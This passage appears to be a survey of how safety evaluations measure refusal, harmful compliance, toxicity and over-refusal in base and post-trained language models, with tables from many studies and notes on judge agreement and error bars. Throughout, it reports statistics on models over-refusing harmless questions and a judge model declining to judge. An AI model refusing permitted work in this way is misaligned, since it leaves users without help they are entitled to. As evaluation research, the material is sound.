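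Xie and colleagues compared many of these instruments with human labels on 4,400 responses. The third column below is inferred from what each instrument looks for, and their study did not test it.

| Instrument | What it looks for | Likely label for rambling text | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Stock refusal phrases | Compliance | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Unsafe content | Safe, unless it mentions something dangerous | 0.39 |
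| WildGuard | Refusal and harm, separately | Not a refusal, not harmful | 0.61 |
| SORRY-Bench evaluator | Substantial help with the request | Refusal | 0.81 |
| Perspective API | Toxic language | Low score, unless it is abusive | 0.01 |

The SORRY-Bench evaluator had an advantage because its training labels came from the same people and followed the same definition as the labels it was tested on. Llama Guard and Perspective scored low partly because they measure something different.

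General-purpose chat models can also act as judges, but some refuse to. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge with step-by-step reasoning, it often reacted to the unsafe instruction and declined to judge. With those cases counted as disagreements, its kappa was −0.51.

### Checking the judge

Raw agreement between two judges can be misleading. In *MUSE* (2026), WildGuard and a GPT-based judge agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 responses, but their kappa was only 0.65. Kappa is

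$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply a $p_e$ of about 95%. Almost all the responses were harmless, so two judges could agree nearly all the time without being much good at spotting the harmful ones.

Harm seems to be harder to label than refusal. WildGuard's human annotators had a kappa of 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.50 on whether it was harmful. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three extra judges matched the main judges on 94% to 95% of refusal labels but only 85% to 91% of compliance labels. These figures are weaker evidence because they are raw percentages on different sets of prompts.

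A practical solution is to label a separate sample from each version by hand, because a judge that is 95% accurate on the pooled responses may be making most of its errors on the base model. In Maddula's audit, the judge and the human agreed least at the boundary between safe responses and comprehension failures. The judge chose comprehension failure more often than the human did, so this fourth class can be overused, too.

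### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher gives 100 harmful prompts to a base model and to its chat-aligned version, scores the 200 responses with a phrase list, then reads them all and sorts them into the four classes.

| Responses per 100 prompts | Base | Chat-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Phrase list** | | |
| Refusal phrase found | 14 | 78 |
| No refusal phrase | 86 | 22 |
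| **Four classes** | | |
| Refusal | 21 | 84 |
| Harmful compliance | 18 | 6 |
| Harmless or evasive answer | 23 | 9 |
| Incoherent or off-topic text | 38 | 1 |

If the researcher counts every response without a refusal phrase as dangerous, the base model fails on 86 prompts and the chat model on 22, a gap of 64 points. Most of these responses, however, would not help anyone. Counts of harmful compliance are 18 for the base model and 6 for the chat model, a gap of 12 points.

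The ratio between the versions changes little, from 3.9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so it is still fair to say that the base model gives harmful help three times as often. Leaving out the incoherent responses widens the gap again, to 29% (18 of 62) versus 6% (6 of 99). These percentages may be more relevant if users can try again until they get a readable answer.

### How precise a rate is

The base model's refusal rate in the example is 21%, but another 100 prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger population. For yes-or-no labels, the standard error is

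$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.21\times0.79}{100}}\approx0.041,$$

and the 95% interval is $0.21\pm1.96\times0.041$, or about 13% to 29%. This covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't include errors by the judge, and benchmark prompts are rarely a random sample of anything.

The formula is also unreliable when the observed rate is near zero. If a model gives no harmful answers, the calculated standard error is 0, but a model with a true rate of 3% would still give no harmful answers to 100 prompts about one time in twenty.

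Miller recommends estimating the gap between two versions from the difference on each prompt, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Suppose four of the invented prompts drew harmful answers from both versions, 14 from the base model only and two from the chat model only. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives an interval of about 3 to 21 points for the 12-point gap. Pairing them by prompt narrows it to about 4.5 to 19.5.

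Sampling each prompt ten times produces 1,000 responses, and it is tempting to put $n=1{,}000$ into the formula. That would shrink the interval to between 18.5% and 23.5%. But if the model always gives the same kind of response to a given prompt, the extra 900 responses contain no new information and the right interval is still 13% to 29%. Real models fall somewhere in between. The simplest remedy is to average the samples for each prompt first and then compute the standard error across the 100 averages:

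$$\text{variance of the overall rate}=\frac{\text{variance between prompts}+(\text{variance within a prompt})/K}{n},$$

where $K$ is the number of samples per prompt. Raising $K$ reduces only the second term, so new prompts are usually worth more than new samples.

Ignoring this can cause a large error. Miller found that standard errors were up to three times as large when they accounted for grouping. *evalci* (2026) cites that figure when discussing repeated sampling, but Miller measured it on reading-comprehension questions that shared a passage. The size of the correction for repeated answers depends on how consistent the model is.

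*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how consistently four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters respond to the same harmful prompt. Each model answered 876 prompts 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every response as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. One odd response in 20 puts a prompt in that group, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels were unreliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the multi-sample result 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

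Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware and noise in the judge. A two-way score would have made temperature 1 look safest because compliance was lowest there, but Larsen warns that the low compliance may be due to less coherent responses.

### How small changes in procedure move the score

Fraser and colleagues tested how much a safety score can change for reasons that most researchers would consider trivial. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each and no safety-related questions. They trained with LoRA for five epochs (passes through the data), saved a checkpoint after each epoch, and repeated every run with five random seeds. Including some extra runs on answers that Llama had written itself, they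 produced 150 checkpoints. They tested each checkpoint on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts at temperatures 0 and 0.7 and scored the responses with the benchmark's own evaluator.

The largest spread between seeds came from Llama after four epochs on Dolly. At temperature 0.7, one seed gave a fulfilment rate of 0.73 and another gave 0.82, a difference equivalent to about 40 prompts, even though the data, settings and prompts were the same. Some of that difference comes from randomness in the training and some from randomness in the responses. Repeated tests of a single checkpoint also varied, generally by more after fine-tuning than before.

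Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average score for the fine-tuned Llama models but made no clear difference for the Mistral models. The Llama ranges overlapped so much that a researcher using only one seed could have concluded the opposite. A five-point difference in safety between two fine-tuned models may well depend on the choice of seed, though the overall effect of fine-tuning doesn't, since it raised the fulfilment rate in every combination of model and dataset.

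Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which are the names of the base releases. If they used those models, part of the increase may have come from the models learning to give coherent answers, since the SORRY-Bench evaluator counts incoherent text as refusal. The scores don't distinguish this effect from a loss of safety.

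Xie and colleagues found that leaving out the chat template's markers raised fulfilment by 7 to 30 points for Llama 2 and Gemma models but barely changed it for Llama 3 models.

### What a comparison has to disclose

Readers can interpret a published comparison only if it gives:

- the exact checkpoints, and the full prompt each one received, including any template, system prompt or worked examples;
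- the temperature, length limit, stopping rule and number of samples per prompt;
- the judge's name, version and instructions, and how it labels empty, cut-off and repetitive responses;
- the count in each outcome class for each version, with harmful and harmless prompts kept apart;
- the judge's agreement with human labels on each version's responses, as a kappa and not just a percentage;
- the number of distinct prompts, with intervals that treat repeated samples as a group;
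- for fine-tuned models, the number of training seeds and the range of results across them.

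## How often each version refuses harmful requests

Chat-aligned models refuse most direct requests for harmful help. Some base models refuse about half of them, at least when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. This contradicts a common assumption from 2024 that base models do not refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a paper about how chat models represent refusal internally, states that assumption as background. Post-training still raises the refusal rate substantially, and most of the increase usually comes in the first stage.

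### Three base models and their chat versions

The 2024 study that described Llama 1's "incompetent refusals" tested the assumption with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. It covered three base models and a chat version of each: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 1 7B, whose chat version was Vicuna 7B. Each model responded to every request once, with greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). Refusals were counted with a phrase list.

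The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%.

The prompt format varied between pairs. Qwen's base model worked well with the Qwen chat template, so the researchers used that. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's template, so they added colons and changed the second speaker's name from "model" to "assistant". For Llama 1, they used Vicuna's format without its system prompt, which could have shown a base model how it was supposed to behave.

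The exact rates are not very reliable, as the researchers acknowledge, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot. Llama 1 refused about half of the 100 requests, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%. The chat models' 90% rate doesn't apply to chat models in general. Including Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which rarely refused in *Refuse without Refusal*, would have lowered it considerably.

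Nor does the 48% mean that the base models helped with the other 52%, since Llama 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction.

### One base model at 13% and 100%

The base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare transcript, where it often wrote nonsense. It refused all of them when given Vicuna's system prompt as well, which describes a polite assistant but doesn't mention harm, safety or refusing. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that predates ChatGPT.

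The weights were the same both times, so the 87-point difference came entirely from the prompt. Presumably the model predicted that a polite AI assistant would decline. As one participant in the discussion of these results suggested, a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

This means that a base model's refusal rate is meaningful only for a given prompt. A chat-aligned model's rate depends on the prompt too, but its developer has trained it to answer as one particular character even when the prompt doesn't describe that character. If only the chat version gets a system prompt describing a helpful assistant, some of the gap between the two versions will come from that description. And a base model that refuses everything under one prompt isn't safe in any useful sense, because anyone who downloads it can write a different prompt.

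### Short refusals and long ones

Many refusals from the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models looked much like those from their chat versions. Llama 1's refusals, including the incompetent ones, were short and blunt, while Vicuna gave long, moralising explanations.

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's house. A refusal in Llama 1's style might be "I don't know how to do that." One in Vicuna's style might be "I'm sorry, but I can't help with entering someone's home without permission. This is illegal and could cause serious distress. If you are locked out of your own home, please contact a locksmith." Both count equally towards a refusal rate, but only the second gives the harm as its reason. The first claims a lack of ability, so a prompt that introduced the responder as an expert might well prevent it.

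Refusals of the first sort are not limited to base models. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, gave 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A judge model labelled every response safe, which the researchers counted as a refusal rate of 100%. But it also rated 96% of those responses as low-quality text, and the researchers found that the model often failed to engage with the prompt at all. They conclude that its apparent safety came mostly from weak Hausa. (They call this their "base model", but it is a post-trained model that served as the starting model for their own fine-tuning.)

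### Harmful answers before and after post-training

Few studies report refusal rates for each stage of training. Most report the rate of harmful compliance, often called the "attack success rate" or "unsafe rate". This rate may fall because the model refuses more often or because it gives more useless answers.

*How I Aligned Your Model* has the widest comparison, covering five model families, and uses "base" only for pretrained models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on two sets of harmful prompts: AyaRT, which is multilingual, and the English part of MultiJail. "SFT" is the developer's own checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, where the study included one, and "final" is the instruct release.

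| Family | AyaRT, base | AyaRT, SFT | AyaRT, final | MultiJail, base | MultiJail, SFT | MultiJail, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 19.8 | – | 0.8 | 8.9* | – | 1.6 |
| Apertus | 12.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 4.8* | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 7.0* | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.5 | – | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | 0.0 |
| Apertus v1.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

*More than half of the replies ran to the length limit, so these figures are less reliable.

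The researchers conclude that models acquire most of their safety during instruction tuning. That fits Llama 3.1 and the first Apertus model well, but not Qwen3.5 or Apertus v1.5, whose base models already gave hardly any harmful answers.

Incoherence doesn't seem to be the main reason, at least for Apertus v1.5. Its base model already declined requests, including many that it should have answered. Post-training made the model refuse less on four of five sets of harmless prompts and more on the fifth, OR-Bench. On the harmless questions in XSTest, the refusal rate fell from 30% to 4%.

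For the other base models, unusable text makes the rates of harmful answers hard to interpret. The Llama 3.1 base model scored 0% for harmful answers on the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, although it was the worst of the five on AyaRT. The judge could score fewer than half of its replies. On another set of prompts, in 44 languages, the first Apertus base model gave harmful answers 3.1% of the time and its instruct version 10.5%. This is weak evidence that post-training made the model more harmful, because some languages contributed fewer than 30 scored responses. In English alone, the base model's rate was higher, at 8.7% versus 5.0% for the instruct version.

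Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.3% of HarmBench requests in English but to an average of 21.5% across 60 languages. Its refusal training evidently didn't carry over well to translated requests.

### Olmo 3 at each stage

Latif and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, and found no steady improvement in safety across them. Each checkpoint responded once to each of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts and 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, another safety benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each response safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for five of the checkpoints.

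| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

In the Instruct branch, supervised fine-tuning removed 36 of the 39 points on SORRY-Bench. Preference training and reinforcement learning then made the model slightly less safe, and on AILuminate they doubled its rate of unsafe answers. The finished model is still far safer than the base model on both tests.

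The base model's rate of unsafe answers is much less certain. Latif and colleagues found that it answered 39% of SORRY-Bench prompts unsafely, while *How I Aligned Your Model* reported 5.7% on AyaRT. Burnat and Davidson's figures, from a small set that included harmless requests, were between 20% and 26%. These studies used different prompts and judges, and treated unusable replies differently. The figures are so far apart that comparing a base model's rate from one study with a chat model's from another would be a mistake.

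The Think branch was less safe than the Instruct branch at the same stages. The two had different training data, so learning to reason may not have been the cause. Latif and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, in which users can switch written-out reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion, although the difference at 8 billion was just short of statistical significance. Some of the gap between Olmo's branches may therefore come from reasoning before answering.

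The RL-Zero checkpoints, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, had unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench from 10.3% (the checkpoint trained on instruction-following) to 55.7% (the one labelled "General"). The drop from 39.0% to 10.3% is surprising because none of these models had a supervised stage in which to copy refusals. The training may have brought out refusals the base model could already make, or it may have made the model's answers less useful to someone with bad intentions. The unsafe rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

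### Preference training can move refusals either way

In Olmo 3, preference training with DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both branches. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier family of models from the same institute, reports a similar but smaller drop in safety. The 405-billion-parameter model's average on six safety tests, where higher is safer, was 87.7 after supervised fine-tuning, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after reinforcement learning. Its average on other tasks rose at each stage, from 76.3 to 79.0 and then 80.0.

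These changes are small, and both recipes come from one institute, so they are not independent evidence. Post-training data probably matters much more than the number of stages. Nous Hermes 3 405B, which another developer built on the same Llama 3.1 base model, scored 65.8 on the same six tests, 21 points below the finished Tulu model. Meta's instruct version scored 86.8.

Averages like these aren't refusal rates. The one that Ettinger and colleagues use for Olmo 3 combines resistance to harmful requests and jailbreaks with accuracy on XSTest and scores on two other tests, one of social bias and one of hazardous knowledge. Wrong answers on the hazardous knowledge test raise the score, so a model could improve its average by answering more virology questions incorrectly, without refusing any more requests.

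DPO can also make a model both safer and more helpful. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the researchers fine-tuned the Apertus 8B base model on their own mixture of refusals, harmless requests and general instructions, then applied DPO. The share of harmful answers on HarmBench, averaged over 60 languages, fell from 14.2% for the base model to 3.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.5% after DPO. DPO reduced over-refusal from 13.5% to 7.7%.

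The preference pairs help explain this result. In a parallel run that started from the Apertus instruct model, 91% of the 58,272 pairs concerned harmless prompts and favoured a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal. The rest favoured a refusal over a harmful answer that the model had given. Most harmful prompts produced no pair because the model never complied with them after supervised fine-tuning. The training therefore concentrated on the model's mistakes, most of which were unnecessary refusals.

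The content of the pairs is only part of the explanation, however. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models that can answer in Arabic and tested them on 12,077 Arabic prompts, about a tenth of them harmful. At least four of the models they call "base" are released instruct models, so the study measures how extra training affects models that already refuse. The table shows results for two of the models through both stages.

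| Model and prompt type | Starting model refused | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful | 69.9% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmless | 8.3% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful | 79.6% | 92.8% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmless | 10.6% | 22.0% | 31.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning made both models refuse more prompts of every kind. DPO, using preference pairs of the same design for both models, then made Qwen refuse less and Llama refuse more. Llama's results also varied widely between runs. With another version of the DPO data, it refused 29.5% of harmless prompts after one run and 74.8% after another. The data files for the two runs listed the examples in different orders, but the software may have reshuffled them, so the order isn't necessarily the cause.

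These supervised fine-tuning runs used both helpful answers and refusals. When Zbib and colleagues trained on refusals alone, all five models soon refused more than 80% of harmless prompts, three of them within ten training steps. A high refusal rate is therefore easy to produce and isn't much of an achievement on its own.

Zbib and colleagues also had people read a sample of the responses. Of 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some help, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user safely. Even for post-trained models, only a little over half of the failures to refuse were clearly harmful.

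In the Hausa study, Lemofouet and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 corrected examples improved the quality of the model's refusals but led it to refuse 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO cut that to 11.0%, but about 95% of the model's responses to harmful prompts were again low-quality text. The refusal rate on harmful prompts did not reflect any of these changes because it was 100% at every stage.

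### Why base models refuse at all

Base models learn from text, so any tendency to refuse before post-training must come from that text. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which lead to different predictions about models trained before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Possible source of refusals | What it predicts for models trained before ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Chatbot transcripts on the web | Few refusals, and none in a chatbot's style |
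| Instruction data mixed into pretraining | Refusals only if the developer added data that contained them |
| Filtering of unsafe text | Refusals whenever the filtering was strict, regardless of date |
| Ordinary human refusals | Some refusals, mostly short and often about not knowing how |

Chatbot transcripts are the most obvious possible source of the base models' refusals. People have posted many ChatGPT responses online, including refusals, and the training data of newer base models presumably includes some of them. But transcripts can't be the only source, because Llama 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, and all the web text in its training data dates from before November 2022. Pythia refused some too. The three-pair comparison also cites earlier evidence from Qi and colleagues of refusals by the Llama 2 7B base model, which has a knowledge cutoff of September 2022. Transcripts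 better explain the style of the refusals, since the newer Qwen and Gemma base models sounded like chatbots and Llama 1 didn't.

**Instruction data** in pretraining probably affects how often some families' base models refuse. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes adding instruction data to pretraining and using earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. The makeup of Qwen 1.5's training data is less clear, but its base model handles the chat template easily, which suggests something similar. But instruction data doesn't necessarily teach a model to refuse. Olmo 3's developers also added it late in pretraining, and Latif and colleagues found that the base model still gave unsafe answers more than a third of the time. The effect presumably depends on whether the added examples include refusals.

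If a developer filters out pages that answer harmful requests, refusals make up a larger share of the remaining replies, and the model learns to predict them more often. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering its pretraining data to reduce unsafe text, which may have contributed to Gemma's refusals, but nobody has tested this by training Gemma with and without the filter. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) provides more direct evidence that changing pretraining can make a base model safer. It reports cutting the success rate of one set of attacks from 9.9% to as little as 1.0%, though its method added reflections on safety rather than only removing text.

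The best guess in the three-pair study is that base models refuse so much because ordinary human refusals, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how", are very common online. This fits Llama 1's short refusals better than the other explanations do. A model trained only on human text could also learn to refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, because people decline to help with crimes, both in fiction and in real conversations.

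The most plausible explanation combines these accounts. Human text seems to be enough to teach a model that people sometimes refuse, and chatbot transcripts, instruction data and filtering may make newer base models refuse more often and more fluently.

It is unclear why Llama 1 refused about half of the requests and Pythia only 13%, when both models predate ChatGPT and both received a transcript without a description of the assistant. Pythia often produced nonsense, so it may have been too weak to follow the conversation. The training data for Pythia and Olmo 3 is public, so researchers could at least count the refusals in each dataset and check whether the model trained on more of them refuses more often.

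## Hateful text, borderline questions and political topics

Post-training usually makes a model less likely to continue a hateful sentence with more hate. It can make the model more or less willing to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, and it tends to give it more definite political positions. The measured size of each effect depends heavily on the prompts and what the researchers count.

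### Continuing a hateful sentence

Hawkins and colleagues gave their 2,400 sentence openings to four base models and to the post-trained versions from the same developers. Each model wrote one continuation per opening at temperature 0. A continuation counted as toxic if the hate-speech classifier scored it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations overall, on the openings chosen for severe toxicity, and on those drawn at random.

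| Family | All, base | All, post-trained | Severe, base | Severe, post-trained | Random, base | Random, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 14.0 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The overall rate of hate speech fell in every family, by about a third for Llama 2 and by nine tenths for Gemma 2. The totals overstate how often base models would write hate speech in ordinary use, because severe openings make up over 40% of the set. On random openings, no base model wrote hate speech more than 2.2% of the time.

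Llama 2's toxic continuations fell from 220 to 150, with 74 fewer on severe openings and four more on all the others. On the 100 openings about gender, the share of its continuations that were toxic rose from 7% to 15%. This rise may be chance, since its 95% interval is about −1 to 17 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Across all 16 such comparisons (four model families and four demographic groups), the rate fell in 13. The other two increases were Llama 2 on race, from 11% to 12%, and Llama 3.1 on religion, from 4% to 9%.

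*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports far higher toxicity rates. It takes toxic and non-toxic openings from DecodingTrust, a collection of safety and reliability tests, and scores the continuations with the Perspective API.

| Model | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
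| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |

The base models almost always matched the tone of a toxic opening, usually following insults or swearing with more of the same. Post-training removed 87% of Llama's toxicity on non-toxic openings but only 36% on toxic ones, which gave the model more toxic language to imitate. In one published example, the model finishes an insult and then declines to engage with that kind of language.

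The percentages are more likely to be the share of openings that produced at least one toxic continuation than the average toxicity scores Zhang and colleagues describe. The paper also reports that the Llama base model's expected *maximum* score on toxic openings was 0.84, and an average can't be higher than the maximum.

Some post-training doesn't reduce toxicity. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Llama 7B and three sizes of Pythia with supervised fine-tuning, then with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. They used about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell slightly after preference training, so the net change was negligible.

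They attribute this to the training data. Perspective rated 5.7% of the preferred responses as toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate all the preferred responses, including the toxic ones, while preference training teaches it to favour the preferred response in each pair, which is usually the less toxic one. The two effects could roughly cancel out.

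The training was probably strong enough to matter, because it had a large effect on another test. After it, the models agreed with stereotyped statements, such as claims that a racial group is addicted to drugs, over 80% of the time, up from under 40%. Li and colleagues suspect that examples of helpfulness taught the models to agree with whatever the user said.

### Three toxicity rates for one model

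Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced toxic text 4.1% of the time in tests by Hawkins and colleagues, 39.5% in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) and 62.8% on the toxic openings used by Zhang and colleagues. Unlike the other two, the 39.5% figure is based on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups.

The choice of classifier probably explains more of the gap between the lowest and highest figures than the prompts do. Both studies used toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and Hawkins and colleagues found a rate of only 7.2% even on its severe openings. Their classifier detects abuse aimed at groups such as women or Muslims, so it should ignore most ordinary swearing, which Perspective counts as toxic.

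The number of continuations matters too. If each one has a probability $p$ of being toxic and the researcher draws $k$ independently, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.2$ and $k=5$, this is 67%. For the same model and prompts, a study that scores the worst of five continuations can therefore report a rate more than three times as high as one that scores a single continuation.

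Differences in training data, rather than anything above, most likely explain why post-training reduced toxicity in two of the studies but not in the third. The first two tested finished models from Meta, Google and Mistral, while in the third, Li and colleagues trained their own models on one general-purpose dataset.

Later training can also reverse the improvement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,200 toxic openings to compare instruct models with reasoning models made from them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average toxicity score was 17.7 for the instruct models, 31.4 for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning and 41.9 for those fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. A system prompt that prohibited toxic text lowered the instruct models' score to 13.5 but lowered the fine-tuned reasoning models' score only to 40.9.

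One round of fine-tuning made the reasoning models both more toxic and more likely to refuse. They refused 83% of short, harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, while the instruct models refused under 1%.

A low toxicity score doesn't rule out prejudice. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research in which models showed little prejudice when the prompt stated a person's race, but a lot when it only hinted at race through African American English. This was especially true of models trained on human feedback. Another study in the review found that extra preference training reduced explicit but not implicit bias. Post-training may partly teach models to avoid stating prejudiced opinions that still influence their outputs, and a toxicity classifier can't detect that influence.

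### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test for the opposite error, over-refusal. It has 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. One type uses words with both an innocent and a dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others cover violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are unsafe counterparts with minimal changes, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process, included to catch models that answer everything.

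In the original tests, Llama 2 70B Chat fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with its default system prompt and 14% without it. It partly refused another 22% with the prompt and 16% without it, for example by warning against killing time at the airport and then suggesting ways to do it. Mistral 7B Instruct fully refused fewer than 1%, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Röttger and colleagues attributed the unnecessary refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

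OR-Bench is much larger. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes its three parts: a main set of about 80,000 harmless prompts that sometimes trigger refusals, a harder subset of over 1,000, and a set of toxic prompts that a model should refuse. The benchmark's judge prompt, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reuses word for word, has three labels for responses: direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal. Both kinds of refusal count towards the over-refusal rate. None of the labels covers incoherent text, so the test suits chat models better than base models.

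*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of matched versions, using three base models trained in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was ORPO, a preference method that, like DPO, learns from chosen and rejected responses. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that each version refused and the percentage of harmful StrongREJECT prompts, some disguised as jailbreaks, that it answered unsafely.

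| Version | Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmless | Gemma 2 9B, refused harmless | Qwen3 8B, refused harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers | Gemma 2 9B, unsafe answers | Qwen3 8B, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.0 | 0.4 | 17.2 | 65.5 | 72.1 | 33.3 |
| Supervised | 59.6 | 36.0 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 7.4 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 42.8 | 0.8 | 24.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| ORPO | 34.4 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

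Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised over-refusal by 36 to 54 points. The other two methods led to less over-refusal and fewer unsafe answers than this in all three families, so a safer model doesn't have to refuse that many harmless questions. Gemma trained with reasoning refused hardly any more harmless questions than its base model, while its unsafe answers fell from 72% to 8%. The ORPO runs used a different mix of prompts, which may explain part of their results. Refusals on XSTest were detected with a phrase list, which may have misclassified some of the base models' output.

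Developers' own post-training recipes can produce much less over-refusal. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 8.8% of XSTest's harmless questions in *FalseReject* (2025), against 59.6% for the supervised version that Nguyen and colleagues made from the same base model. The judges differed, but that is unlikely to account for a 50-point gap. Training can also remove over-refusal that was already in the base model, as with Apertus v1.5, which refused far fewer of these questions after post-training.

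The Arabic tests by Zbib and colleagues suggest that the training data largely determine which prompts a model refuses. Their five starting models refused between 8% and 29% of harmless prompts. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed that range to between 14% and 23%. The rate rose for the Llama and Qwen models, which had refused few of these prompts, and fell for ALLaM and Fanar, two models built for Arabic. Fanar's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 29% to 14%, while its refusals of harmful prompts rose from 75% to 90%.

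Preference training can also weaken appropriate refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used DPO to train one group of models on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. The models' refusal rate fell by only 1.6 points on AdvBench, which contains blatantly harmful requests, but by 15.5 points on XSTest's unsafe questions. In a related run with a lower learning rate, the models still refused about half of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, so preference training had not made them permissive in general.

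XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between the best models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of its harmless questions, but 6% to 33% of OR-Bench's hard subset. For hosted models, some of the apparent over-refusal comes from separate filters. Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of the hard prompts, and a filter blocked another 17.4%. Downloaded open-weight models run without these filters, so their refusal rates are difficult to compare with those of hosted models.

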